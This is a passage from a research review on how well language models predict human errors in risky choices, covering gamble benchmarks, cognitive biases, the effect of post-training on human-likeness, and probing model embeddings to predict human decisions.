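A correlation also doesn't measure how confident the predictions are. With reasoning, a model gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everybody would choose one machine. The mean squared error, which averages the squared gap between the predicted and actual shares, penalises this. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo both scored about 0.16, where lower is better. The reported errors and correlations imply that the human shares had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points around 50%, so predicting 50% for every problem would score about 0.05,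 better than any of the models. Asking GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo to reason about the share directly only reduced their error to 0.12–0.13. An observer who used such overconfident predictions to infer people's preferences would mistake common errors for unusual tastes.

More encouragingly, when GPT-4-Turbo chose as a participant without reasoning first, its choices correlated at 0.57 with people's and at only 0.41 with expected value. If expected value correlates at about 0.6 with people's choices, a model that resembled people only through expected value would correlate with them at about 0.41 × 0.6, or 0.25. The rest of the correlation must come from something else, perhaps a shared attraction to large prizes.

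The other result came from asking GPT-4o to reason about what a monkey would choose. The correlation between its answers and expected value fell to 0.87, from about 0.97 in matching prompts about men and women of various ages. The correlation between its answers and human choices rose to 0.63, from between 0.53 and 0.55. So GPT-4o could produce errors that resembled human ones, but did so more readily when the prompt was about a monkey. This was one variation on one model and doesn't offer a practical method, but it suggests that a model may have learned more about human choices than its default answers show.

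### Reasoning models and risk

Those five models are now old, and later tests have used better scoring. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, had 45 models predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including choices13k. Leaving aside a small adjustment for each dataset, their score is

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

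where the distance measures how far two sets of shares differ, and an even split gives every option the same probability. Suppose 70% of people take the ticket. A model that predicts 80% scores 50, and one that predicts 90% scores 0, no better than predicting 50%.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. The leading models did better on opinion surveys than on the choices13k gambles or moral dilemmas. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score slightly, to 39.5, and chain of thought barely changed the scores of two other models. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is a poor match for people's quick judgments.

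Many later studies record only what models choose for themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave models choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and some followed expected value closely. GPT-5.2 took the gamble on 99.2% of trials when it was worth more than the sure amount and on 2.6% when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, taking the gamble on 83.5% and 10.8% of those trials, respectively.

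Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1. Conversational models were less rational, but they didn't resemble people much either. Among the leading models of both kinds, the highest correlation with people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People correlated with expected value at only 0.14, probably because the experiment used gambles that bring out human departures from it. The experiment had three basic pairs of gambles, varied in order, wording and format, so the exact figures may not carry over to other problems.

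Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, which might show whether the models differ from people in bias or in noise. In their preferred version, people and GPT-5.1 had almost the same attitude to money and to probability but differed in consistency, measured by β. For gains, β was 96 for people and 1,000 for GPT-5.1, the highest value the fit allowed. For losses, it was 802 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for people, whose choices were therefore close to random. This suggests that GPT-5.1 differs from people mainly in being less noisy. But under another version of prospect theory, which fitted about as well, the same people were extremely risk-averse and badly distorted probabilities. The data did not settle which description was right, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

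People and models differed more clearly in trials that listed past payouts instead of stating probabilities. In these trials, people's choices were more in line with expected value, while those of all the leading models were less so.

### The St. Petersburg game

A model may give a human-looking answer to a well-known problem and still respond wrongly when the problem changes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested this on 28 models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value:

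½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The total is infinite, but people typically offer only a small sum to play.

At the more random of two sampling settings, 26 of the 28 models also gave finite bids, with a median of $10. Huang and colleagues then capped the game at 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if heads never came. The 20 tosses contribute $20 to the expected value and the final prize adds another dollar, for a total of $21. At the same sampling setting, 26 of the 28 models bid the full $21.

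The capped game is never better than the original, because it pays the same if heads comes within 20 tosses and less if it doesn't. Yet at least 11 models must have offered more for it, because half of the finite bids for the original game were $10 or less and at most two of those models failed to move to the limit. Ordinary caution would not explain offering $10 for the original game and then $21 for a worse one.

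The St. Petersburg game is some 300 years old, and discussions of it often mention people's low bids, so the models could have learned the usual answer without learning what produces it. When Huang and colleagues had the models calculate the infinite expected value first, 23 of the 28 still gave finite bids, which also fits this explanation.

People tend to offer somewhat more when they have more money, but only 5 of the 28 models bid moderately more with $10,000 in hand than with $100. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the question increased the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, and left 73 in the same category. Huang and colleagues used earlier experiments to define a human-like response, and did not give people the same prompts. This limitation matters less for the capped game, where the models' bids conflict with one another.

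Even a model that predicted people's choices in every gamble might not predict their choices in other settings. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared the lottery choices of people and models with the advice they preferred in realistic dilemmas. In both groups, answers to survey questions about risk predicted how risky that advice was, but lottery choices did not.

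### Anchoring, framing and other biases

Kraishan (2026) recounts in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* that GPT-3 made several human-like mistakes on classic psychology questions in early bias tests, but that many of the intuitive errors of early GPT models had weakened or vanished by the time of ChatGPT.

Kraishan tested seven later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management decisions. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in something that should not affect the answer. In the anchoring tests, this was an irrelevant number, like the social security digits that changed what people would pay for chocolate. In the framing tests, the same outcome was described as either a gain or a loss. Kraishan measured how far each model's answer shifted between versions, counting a shift as positive if it was in the direction people's answers usually shift.

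Only anchoring shifted the models in the same direction as people. Its effect size was d = 1.89, meaning the average shift was 1.89 times the typical variation in shifts. Framing had an effect size of −2.35, so the models reliably moved in the opposite direction from people. Escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent), confirmation bias and loss aversion also went in the opposite direction in all seven models, though less reliably.

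More reasoning did not reliably reduce any of this, in contrast to its effect on gambles. An instruction to restate the numbers in the question reduced anchoring on all five items, but with so few items the result could be chance. The effect sizes are large partly because five similar scenarios gave similar results, and they cannot be compared directly with effect sizes that measure variation between people.

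Outside gambles, few experiments give people and models identical questions, so a comparison has to combine different measures. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate framing effect in people. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared people with successive OpenAI models in a gambling task, and *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews work on patience. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment that directly compared the judgments of people and models by counting violations of a standard of sound judgment.

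| Bias or error | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Answers move towards the irrelevant number | Same direction, d = 1.89 (Kraishan) |
| Framing | Moderate effect | Opposite direction, d = −2.35 (Kraishan) |
| Loss aversion | A loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain (Tversky and Kahneman) | In newer OpenAI models, up to GPT-4.1, a loss counts for less than an equal gain |
| Impatience | Later rewards count for less | Later rewards count for even less, in a 2024 study |
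| Violations in judgments | 58.5% | 18.8% for GPT-5 |

Compared with people, the models in the table made fewer errors in judgment and were less averse to losses, but were more impatient. These results suggest that each bias would need its own correction. Adding a fixed amount of error to their predictions could be enough if the models were simply more rational than people.

Studies disagree even about a single bias. *CogBias* cites two 2024 studies in which models showed framing effects about as large as people's. Ge and colleagues found that framing influenced conversational models much more than people but had little effect on reasoning models. Kraishan found the effect reversed in both kinds of model. The studies used different questions and different models, so it is hard to say which difference mattered more. Tests of status quo bias also conflict, as some found that models prefer the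 status quo and others that they prefer change.

Tests like Kraishan's are also weak evidence of what a model knows about human choices, because the models answered the management questions themselves rather than predicting what people would say. A psychologist can resist an anchor and still predict that others will follow it, and a model might do the same. Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did ask models to predict people's choices, but the results for gambles were still poor, so asking for predictions isn't enough by itself to get accurate ones.

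Predictions about a bias can also be right on average and wrong in the details that inference depends on. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, studied how context affects shopping. They had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between ordinary and premium versions of everyday products. In the theory they tested, the value of a product is

u = a · quality − b · price

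where a and b are the attention a shopper gives to quality and price. Someone who sees jam as a treat, as they might in a farm shop, should give more weight to quality and less to price. Someone replacing an empty jar in a convenience store should do the reverse.

All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. But when Sun and colleagues varied price and quality separately in ten of the models, the weights the models gave them both changed in the human direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Both weights changed in the opposite direction in 12%, and only one changed in the human direction in the other 62%. No people took this test, so the human pattern comes from the theory and from earlier experiments.

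These weights determine how a shopper reacts when something changes. A model could correctly predict that people buy the expensive jam in a farm shop but misjudge how many would stop buying it if the price rose by a third. An observer who used that model to infer how much a shopper cares about quality would misread that shopper's reaction to the new price.

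## Does training a model into an assistant make it less like people?

Most of the models in the last section were assistants or reasoning models, so post-training may have removed some of what their base models had learned about human error.

Early results from OpenAI's models hint that training a model into an assistant makes it less like people. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave people and ten OpenAI models 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days and the correct one is 59. People gave the tempting answer to 55% of the puzzles. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave it to 80%, the first ChatGPT model to 15%, and the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT to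 none.

This comparison is weak evidence that training a model to be an assistant removes a human error, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-3-davinci-003 with human feedback, and the later models may have seen many similar puzzles in training. The older model also made this error far more often than people did, so it was not an accurate model of them either. A better test compares a base model with its post-trained version.

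### The Psych-201 comparison

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Psych-201, a dataset they assembled from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what they saw and how they responded. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. Other experiments involved lotteries, slot machines, economic games, logic problems and memory tests.

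The models read each transcript, and Binz and colleagues recorded the probability they gave to each response the participant made. They then averaged the negative log-likelihoods. The best score was 1.557, from the base model Qwen2.5-72B, which is equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21%. (Guessing between two equally likely options would score 0.69, but some of the experiments asked for answers such as freely chosen words, which are much harder to predict.)

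The main comparison covered the open model families Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people's behavior better than its post-trained version did. Binz and colleagues measured the gap by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning (teaching a model to follow requests), 0.14 for reasoning training, and 0.07 for training a model to process images as well as text.

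These effects are small, since by convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a random score from the reasoning model is worse than a random score from its base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had made no difference. Some of the spread in scores comes from people who are hard for any model to predict, so a small d doesn't prove that the lost accuracy is trivial. But the evidence is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its practical importance.

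The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction tuning, the average d rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the newer assistants may also have become better at predicting people, but by less than their base models did.

Post-training reduced accuracy in every domain, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are good at language tasks because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct methods. The reasoning result bears more directly on bounded rationality, because much of the psycholinguistic data is about things like whether someone takes "bunkpunk" for a word, which has little to do with how well people pursue their aims.

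Binz and colleagues gave the models plain transcripts without the special formatting that assistants normally receive, because even the assistants predicted people better that way. The format therefore did not put the assistants at a disadvantage. The models also could not write a chain of thought before each prediction, so the figure for reasoning models reflects changes in the network and not the effect of deliberating about each answer.

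### Overconfidence or different answers?

Post-training might make a model worse at predicting people simply by making it too sure of itself. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, explain why this could happen. In the standard form of RLHF, the ideal end point of training is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(score / τ)

where the score is how highly the scoring model rates an answer, and τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its base version. Answers with high scores gain probability at the expense of all the others.

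Suppose that 70% of people take the ticket and that a base model predicts this exactly. If τ is 1 and one answer scores two points more than the other, training multiplies the odds of the better-rated answer by e², or about 7.4. What this does to the predictions depends on which answer the scoring model favours:

| Model | Probability given to the ticket | Negative log-likelihood | How often its likeliest answer is right |
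|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| After training that favours the ticket | 95% | 0.91 | 70% |
| After training that favours the $6 | 24% | 1.08 | 30% |

Post-training can worsen a model's negative log-likelihood by making the model overconfident or by changing which answer it gives the highest probability. Only the second effect reduces accuracy, the share of human responses that match the model's most likely answer. Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of choices. The post-trained models were consistently less accurate than their base models, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Post-training must also have changed the most likely answer for some models.

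Overconfidence could still explain much of the gap, and it would be the easier part to fix. Dividing all of a model's logits by a temperature greater than 1 makes its predictions less extreme without changing which answer comes first. But no temperature would correct a model that expects most people to take the $6 when most take the ticket. Fitting a temperature to each post-trained model and scoring it again would show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence.

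Hu and colleagues estimated the two effects separately on SimBench by comparing 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models' narrower predictions lowered their scores by 1.74 points, but the other effects of tuning added 6.46, so tuning helped overall. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76% to 24% on a two-option question, and tuning made predictions worse when people were more divided than that.

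### Why a person's earlier choices matter

In Psych-201, the models' input includes everything a participant has done so far in the session. Someone who has taken the ticket nine times will probably take it a tenth time, and a model can predict this without representing the person's reasons. The base models' advantage might therefore come from being better at continuing a person's pattern rather than from a better model of human error.

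Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models both with and without such a history. Their main data were 10,050 human decisions in repeated games, in which people divided money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller's description of a product, or chose whether to cooperate. They measured how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's decisions, and left out comparisons in which both models did poorly. The base model did better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. But the post-trained models did better in the first round, before any history had built up, and in two further datasets without repeated play:

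| Setting | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the post-trained model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

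Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. This makes the predictions more accurate when people behave roughly as theory recommends, and less accurate once people start to retaliate, return favours or build reputations. In the games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

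The results would look much the same if base models were better at continuing a record of someone's behaviour. The lottery results also fit poorly with the first explanation, since psychologists have best documented people's departures from expected value in gambles. The scoring may partly explain the lottery results. Correlation ignores how confident predictions are, so the post-trained models may have been better at ranking the lotteries by popularity while still giving worse probabilities.

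In repeated games, base models won comparisons about five times as often as post-trained models, whether both received plain text or the assistants' chat format, so the prompt format does not explain their advantage. However, the human players' opponents were language models, usually under human names, and people might develop different habits when they play each other.

The cases without a history resemble preference inference more closely, because a rationality model has to predict choices from what the person wants, not from what they did before. The Psych-201 and repeated-game studies did not test whether a base model would correctly change its predictions if the person wanted something else.

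Base models may do more than copy patterns. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) found that larger base models predicted people better in 18 experiments from Psych-201. A tenfold increase in size reduced negative log-likelihood by 0.118 for Qwen3 models and 0.204 for Llama 3 models. The researchers also removed different kinds of information from the transcripts and found that the history of choices alone could not explain the accuracy of models they had fine-tuned on human data. Base models without that fine-tuning might depend more on this history.

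### Reasoning models and conversational models

Different kinds of post-training produce different departures from human behaviour. When Ge and colleagues gave gambles to models and people, the near-rational reasoning models and the conversational models formed two distinct groups. Among the leading models, correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or less between the groups. The order of the gambles hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but changed the conversational models' choices considerably.

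Overall, people's choices were slightly more like those of the conversational models than those of the reasoning models. But the order of the options, like framing, affected people much less than it affected the conversational models, and in this respect people were closer to the reasoning models. A conversational model can therefore be less rational than a reasoning model because it makes mistakes that people don't make. An observer who used a conversational model as a rationality model might excuse a person's choice as an effect of the order of the options when the person had chosen what they wanted.

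Ge and colleagues traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. They fitted β, the measure of consistency, to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It was higher in the version trained for mathematics than in the conversational version, at 1,000 compared with 57 for gains and 403 compared with 0.01 for losses. They also compared two versions of Olmo-3-7B that share a base model. The later stages of post-training had no systematic effect, so the difference may come from the first stage, in which developers train the model on example answers.

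Writing out a chain of thought can have a similar effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obeyed four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more consistently than models that did not. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, almost always took a gamble if its expected value exceeded the sure amount and declined it otherwise. It also weighted probabilities almost correctly and showed little loss aversion, so it lacked most of the features that prospect theory was designed to describe.

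Qwen3-4B also gave lower selling prices than buying prices, whereas people usually ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. It almost always avoided bets with unknown odds, which people also tend to avoid, but less strongly. In choices between money now and money later, it required less extra money for a longer wait than for a shorter one, which makes no sense for someone who dislikes waiting. The larger Qwen3-8B did not have this last problem.

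Prompting a model to behave like a person can also exaggerate a human tendency. Fear makes people somewhat more cautious about gambling, but the models that Tak and colleagues prompted to feel mild fear never gambled.

Reasoning doesn't always change much. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) used language models to predict where people would first click in tests of user interfaces. GPT-5.2 with reasoning matched people's ranking of the possible clicks slightly better than a baseline model without reasoning did (agreement scores of 0.30 and 0.27), but the difference was not statistically significant. Its answers to multiple-choice follow-up questions were less like people's than the baseline's were.

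Post-training can add biases as well as remove them. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that the base models did not have. An assistant's remaining errors may therefore come from post-training rather than from what the base model learned about people.

### Choosing which version to use

The version of a model that best predicts people may also be the hardest to instruct, since a base model may not answer a question when given one. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a partly completed record that left a space for the decision. When they used a looser ending, the total probability base models gave to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

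To use a base model as a rationality model, a researcher would have to write a person's preferences into a document for the model to continue, such as the transcript of an experiment with a participant who cares only about money. Shapira and colleagues described the player as selfish or as concerned with fairness, and the base models kept their advantage. But these descriptions were not based on what the real players wanted, so the result shows only that the advantage persists when the wording changes. On Psych-201, facts about a participant such as age and nationality made almost no difference to the predictions of base models or assistants.

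An assistant is easier to use because someone can describe a person and ask for a percentage. On SimBench, Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction tuning, even though the base version had the best score of any model on Psych-201. Part of the difference comes from how Hu and colleagues obtained the predictions. They calculated the base model's predictions from its token probabilities and asked the assistant to state percentages, because those methods worked best for each kind of model. The questions also didn't include a person's earlier answers, and base models do best when they have them.

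Tuning helped only the larger models in this way. The instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4, far worse than predicting an even split, and its base version did better. The best assistants also often did worse than an even split on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues link this to training that discourages models from expressing such views. This would be a serious weakness when inferring people's preferences, which include some that developers don't want their assistants to express.

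The strongest models are usually available only as assistants. Shapira and colleagues could test only models with downloadable weights, because they had no access to base versions of the closed ones. Binz and colleagues note that even some open models lack base versions, including the larger sizes of the latest Qwen generations. The direct comparisons are therefore weak evidence about today's leading systems. The gap between base and assistant versions grew with each Qwen generation and, in the repeated games, with model size, so the trends so far give no reason to expect it to close by itself.

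The cause seems to be what developers train models to do rather than further training itself, since Binz and colleagues found that further training on records of human choices improved predictions on new tasks. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training changes which patterns of behaviour a model expresses without erasing what it learned about people. If post-training had erased this, the models should have done worse on every task, but they did better on lotteries and games played once.

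## Do a model's internal representations hold more about human error than its answers show?

If Shapira and colleagues are right that post-training doesn't erase what a model learned about people, some knowledge of human error should remain in an assistant even when its answers don't reflect it. Researchers look for this knowledge by predicting human choices from the model's embeddings rather than its answers.

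### Predicting choices from an embedding

The researcher writes a choice problem as text, such as the ticket against the sure $6, and runs the model on it. By the end of the text, the network has turned the problem into an embedding of several thousand numbers. The researcher saves these numbers and leaves the network unchanged. After doing this for many problems, they fit a logistic regression to the rates at which people chose each option:

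P(ticket) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Here e is the embedding, b is a constant, and w · e is the sum of the embedding's numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. With thousands of weights, the formula could coincidentally match the problems it was fitted to. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the predictions on problems not used in the fitting.

A language model computes its own answer in almost the same way. Apart from a rescaling, the logit of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final embedding, with weights learned in training. The regression replaces those weights with ones fitted to human choices. So the final embedding contains at least as much information as the answer. Experiments need to measure how much more it contains and test whether the regression's extra accuracy comes from the embedding or from the human choices used to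 fit the weights.

### Poor answers, informative embeddings

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, applied this method to LLaMA-65B, an early open model from Meta. They called the fitted version CENTaUR, a forerunner of the Centaur model. They used two datasets, choices13k and one in which 60 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines and learned from the payouts. They fitted the regression to 90% of each dataset, used 9% to set the penalty and tested it on the remaining 1%, and repeated this a hundred times with different splits.

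On the slot machines, the untouched model's negative log-likelihood was 46,211.4 over 67,200 choices, or 0.69 per choice, the same as tossing a coin. The regression lowered this to 0.39 per choice, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 68%. For a model psychologists had designed for such tasks, the figure was about 65%. On choices13k, the untouched model again scored close to chance, with a total of 96,248.5, while the regression scored 48,002.3 and BEAST, a leading psychological model of gambling choices, scored 49,448.1.

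Overconfidence and post-training, two explanations from earlier comparisons, can't account for the untouched model's poor score here. Binz and Schulz had already corrected for overconfidence by fitting a temperature to its predictions, and LLaMA-65B was a base model, so it had no post-training. But they used only one prompt template per task, and another might have produced better answers.

On choices13k, the unfitted model also made worse choices than people did, falling short of the best available reward by 1.85 on average, compared with 1.24 for people and 1.35 for the fitted version. Liu and colleagues later found the opposite, excessive rationality, in assistants that reasoned before answering.

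Most of the embeddings' lead over the psychologists' model on the slot machines disappeared when Binz and Schulz let the weights in both models vary from person to person. The embeddings' total fell from 25,968.6 to 23,929.5, while the psychologists' model improved more, from 29,042.5 to 24,166.0.

A harder test used a task that was not used in the fitting. People chose between one option described by its probabilities and another for which they had only seen a series of outcomes, and they gave too much weight to the described option. The original model weighed both kinds equally and predicted people's choices worse than random guessing, while a regression fitted to the other two datasets did the same as people. The model's embeddings may contain something general about how people treat descriptions and experience, or the regression may have learned from choices13k to respond strongly to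 stated percentages and done so again in the new task.

### A model that had only seen arithmetic

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a later model trained as an assistant. Its stated choice probabilities explained 14.2% of the variation in people's choices on choices13k, while embeddings of the same problems, written out in words, explained 66.2%. Prospect theory explained 51.5%.

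Zhu and colleagues then built a much smaller model, Arithmetic-GPT, with about 10 million parameters. They trained it on no sentences, only to predict the next token in a million equations such as 0.5\*100=+50. Calculating the expected value of a gamble requires sums like these, and similar sums give the present value of money that arrives later. To predict people's choices, they wrote each option as an unfinished sum, took the model's embeddings for the two options and for the difference between them, and used these to fit a regression to human choice rates.

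They made four versions of the training data:

- The uniform version drew probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and sums of money evenly between 0 and 300.
- The "ecological" version imitated how often numbers occur in everyday life. It drew probabilities in the proportions suggested by English phrases about chance, which favour values near 0 and 1, and sums of money in the proportions found in withdrawals from British bank accounts, where small amounts are the most common.
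- Two scrambled versions used the same distributions but gave each answer a 50% chance of having the wrong sign.

The main results for gambles come from the same problems that Zhu and colleagues used for fitting. An appendix gives results for held-out problems, including a set of 9,853 choices between money sooner and money later:

| Source of the predictions | Gambles, same problems | Gambles, held out | Money sooner or later, held out |
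|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, stated probabilities | 14.2% | – | – |
| Expected value | 31.6% | – | – |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | – | – |
| LLaMA-3, embeddings of text | 66.2% | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-3, embeddings of sums | 63.6% | 38.6% | 87.6% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological | 70.8% | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform | 69.3% | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological, scrambled | 61.4% | 38.5% | 68.3% |
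| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform, scrambled | 57.5% | 38.5% | 54.0% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% | 84.9% |

(For embeddings, the first column corrects for the number of weights and the others don't, which may be why the untrained model appears to do better on held-out gambles.)

LLaMA-3's text embeddings drop from 66.2% to 54.0% on held-out data. Zhu and colleagues give no held-out result for prospect theory, but its score would probably fall little because it has only a few adjustable parameters. The text embeddings may therefore beat it by only a few percentage points on new gambles.

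Arithmetic-GPT did slightly better than LLaMA-3 on held-out gambles, although it was trained on no text about people. The number frequencies in its ecological training data did carry some information about human life, but this contributed little, since the uniform version scored within about a point of the ecological one. Correct answers in the training data mattered far more, as scrambling the signs lowered the ecological version's score by 19 points. The amount of training data hardly mattered. A model trained on 10,000 equations did as well as one trained on a million, but shrinking the model to about 30,000 parameters cut its score to roughly 31%.

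### What the regression learns from people

A model that encodes nothing about people can still help predict their mistakes. Suppose its embedding contains only two facts about the ticket problem: how far the ticket's expected value falls below $6, and the size of the largest prize. Many people in the data take long shots with big prizes, so a regression fitted to their choices gives the prize a positive weight and predicts the same attraction in new problems.

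Research on probes, which are small models trained to extract information from a network's embeddings, has long distinguished between decodable and encoded information. Information is decodable if a probe can extract it. Saying that a language model encodes knowledge of human error is a stronger claim, because it means the model had learned something about how people err before any probe was trained on human data. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a flexible enough probe can recover anything that could be computed from the original input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. People's choices between gambles can largely be computed from the gambles themselves. A separate network trained on human choices, given only the numbers describing each gamble, explained 62.3% of the variation in choices on held-out problems.

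*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing a probe on arbitrary labels as well as real ones. A probe can only learn arbitrary labels by memorising them, so if it does equally well on both, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about what the network represents. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applied this check to probes that seemed to detect object colours in the internal representations of six models. Probes trained on arbitrary labels did at least as well in every case, so the apparent discovery was false.

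Held-out problems guard against memorising, because a probe can't predict an arbitrary label for a problem it has never seen. But the probe can still learn a human tendency from the training problems and apply it to new ones. Arithmetic-GPT is a better control because it contains no knowledge of people. Even an untrained network is a strong baseline. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can extract substantial information from random features, and the untrained Arithmetic-GPT explained half the variation in choices between money sooner and money later.

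The comparison doesn't show that LLaMA-3 lacks knowledge of human error. Two models can reach similar scores in different ways, and LLaMA-3 was much worse at arithmetic. When asked for the expected values of ecological gambles, it got even the whole-number part right only 39% of the time, while Arithmetic-GPT gave the exact answer an average probability of 98%. On held-out gambles, LLaMA-3's embeddings of text also did 15 points better than its embeddings of sums. The text may have let LLaMA-3 use something it had read about people, or LLaMA-3 may simply represent gambles better when they are written the way people usually describe them.

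*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) adds to the evidence that training on realistic problems, without data on human choices, can produce human-like predictions. Its models learned to solve tasks that a language model had generated to resemble real-life problems, and they predicted individual human choices better than established psychological models did. The language model contributed knowledge of the world rather than knowledge of the mistakes people make in it.

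### Curves that resemble prospect theory

Zhu and colleagues also looked for human distortions in Arithmetic-GPT directly, without fitting anything to human choices. They fed the ecological version single probabilities and sums of money, and reduced each set of embeddings to positions on a line, so that numbers the network represented similarly lay close together. The positions bent in much the way prospect theory describes. Zhu and colleagues fitted the theory's curves to them and concluded that the results matched people quantitatively:

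| Parameter | Arithmetic-GPT | Tversky and Kahneman's students |
|---|---|---|
| γ, distortion of probabilities | 0.58 | 0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses |
| α, how fast value grows with gains | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| λ, weight of losses relative to gains | 1.4 | 2.25 |

The match is good for probabilities but poor for money. A γ of 0.58 turns a 5% chance into a weight of about 0.14, close to the students' 0.13. But an α of 0.42 makes a large prize count for far less than it did for the students. Putting both numbers into the prospect theory formula gives the ticket a value of 0.96 and the sure $6 a value of 2.12. Someone with these curves would take the $6 and value the ticket at about 91 cents, compared with the students' median of $14.

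This doesn't conflict with the accurate predictions, because the regression can reweight the embedding to fit the human data. But the embeddings of the uniform version and of LLaMA-3 showed fewer human-like distortions and still predicted people nearly as well, which suggests that the human-like curves explain little of that accuracy.

### Gambles without numbers

Arithmetic helps less when a problem contains no numbers. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 pairs of gambles that a language model had described in words, without payoffs or probabilities. For example, one option "may seem appealing for its consistency", while another suits people who enjoy the excitement of a larger possible gain. About 31 people chose between the two gambles in each pair.

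Marantz and Plonsky's comparison was fairer to the models' answers than those in the earlier studies, because both methods could learn from human data. They prompted language models to choose as participants would, then fitted a regression from those answers to human choice rates. On 100 held-out problems, predictions from embeddings had a mean squared error of 0.0138, compared with 0.0170 for the best predictions from answers. The typical errors were therefore about 12 and 13 percentage points. Part of each error is unavoidable, since a rate based on 31 people is itself typically off by eight or nine points.

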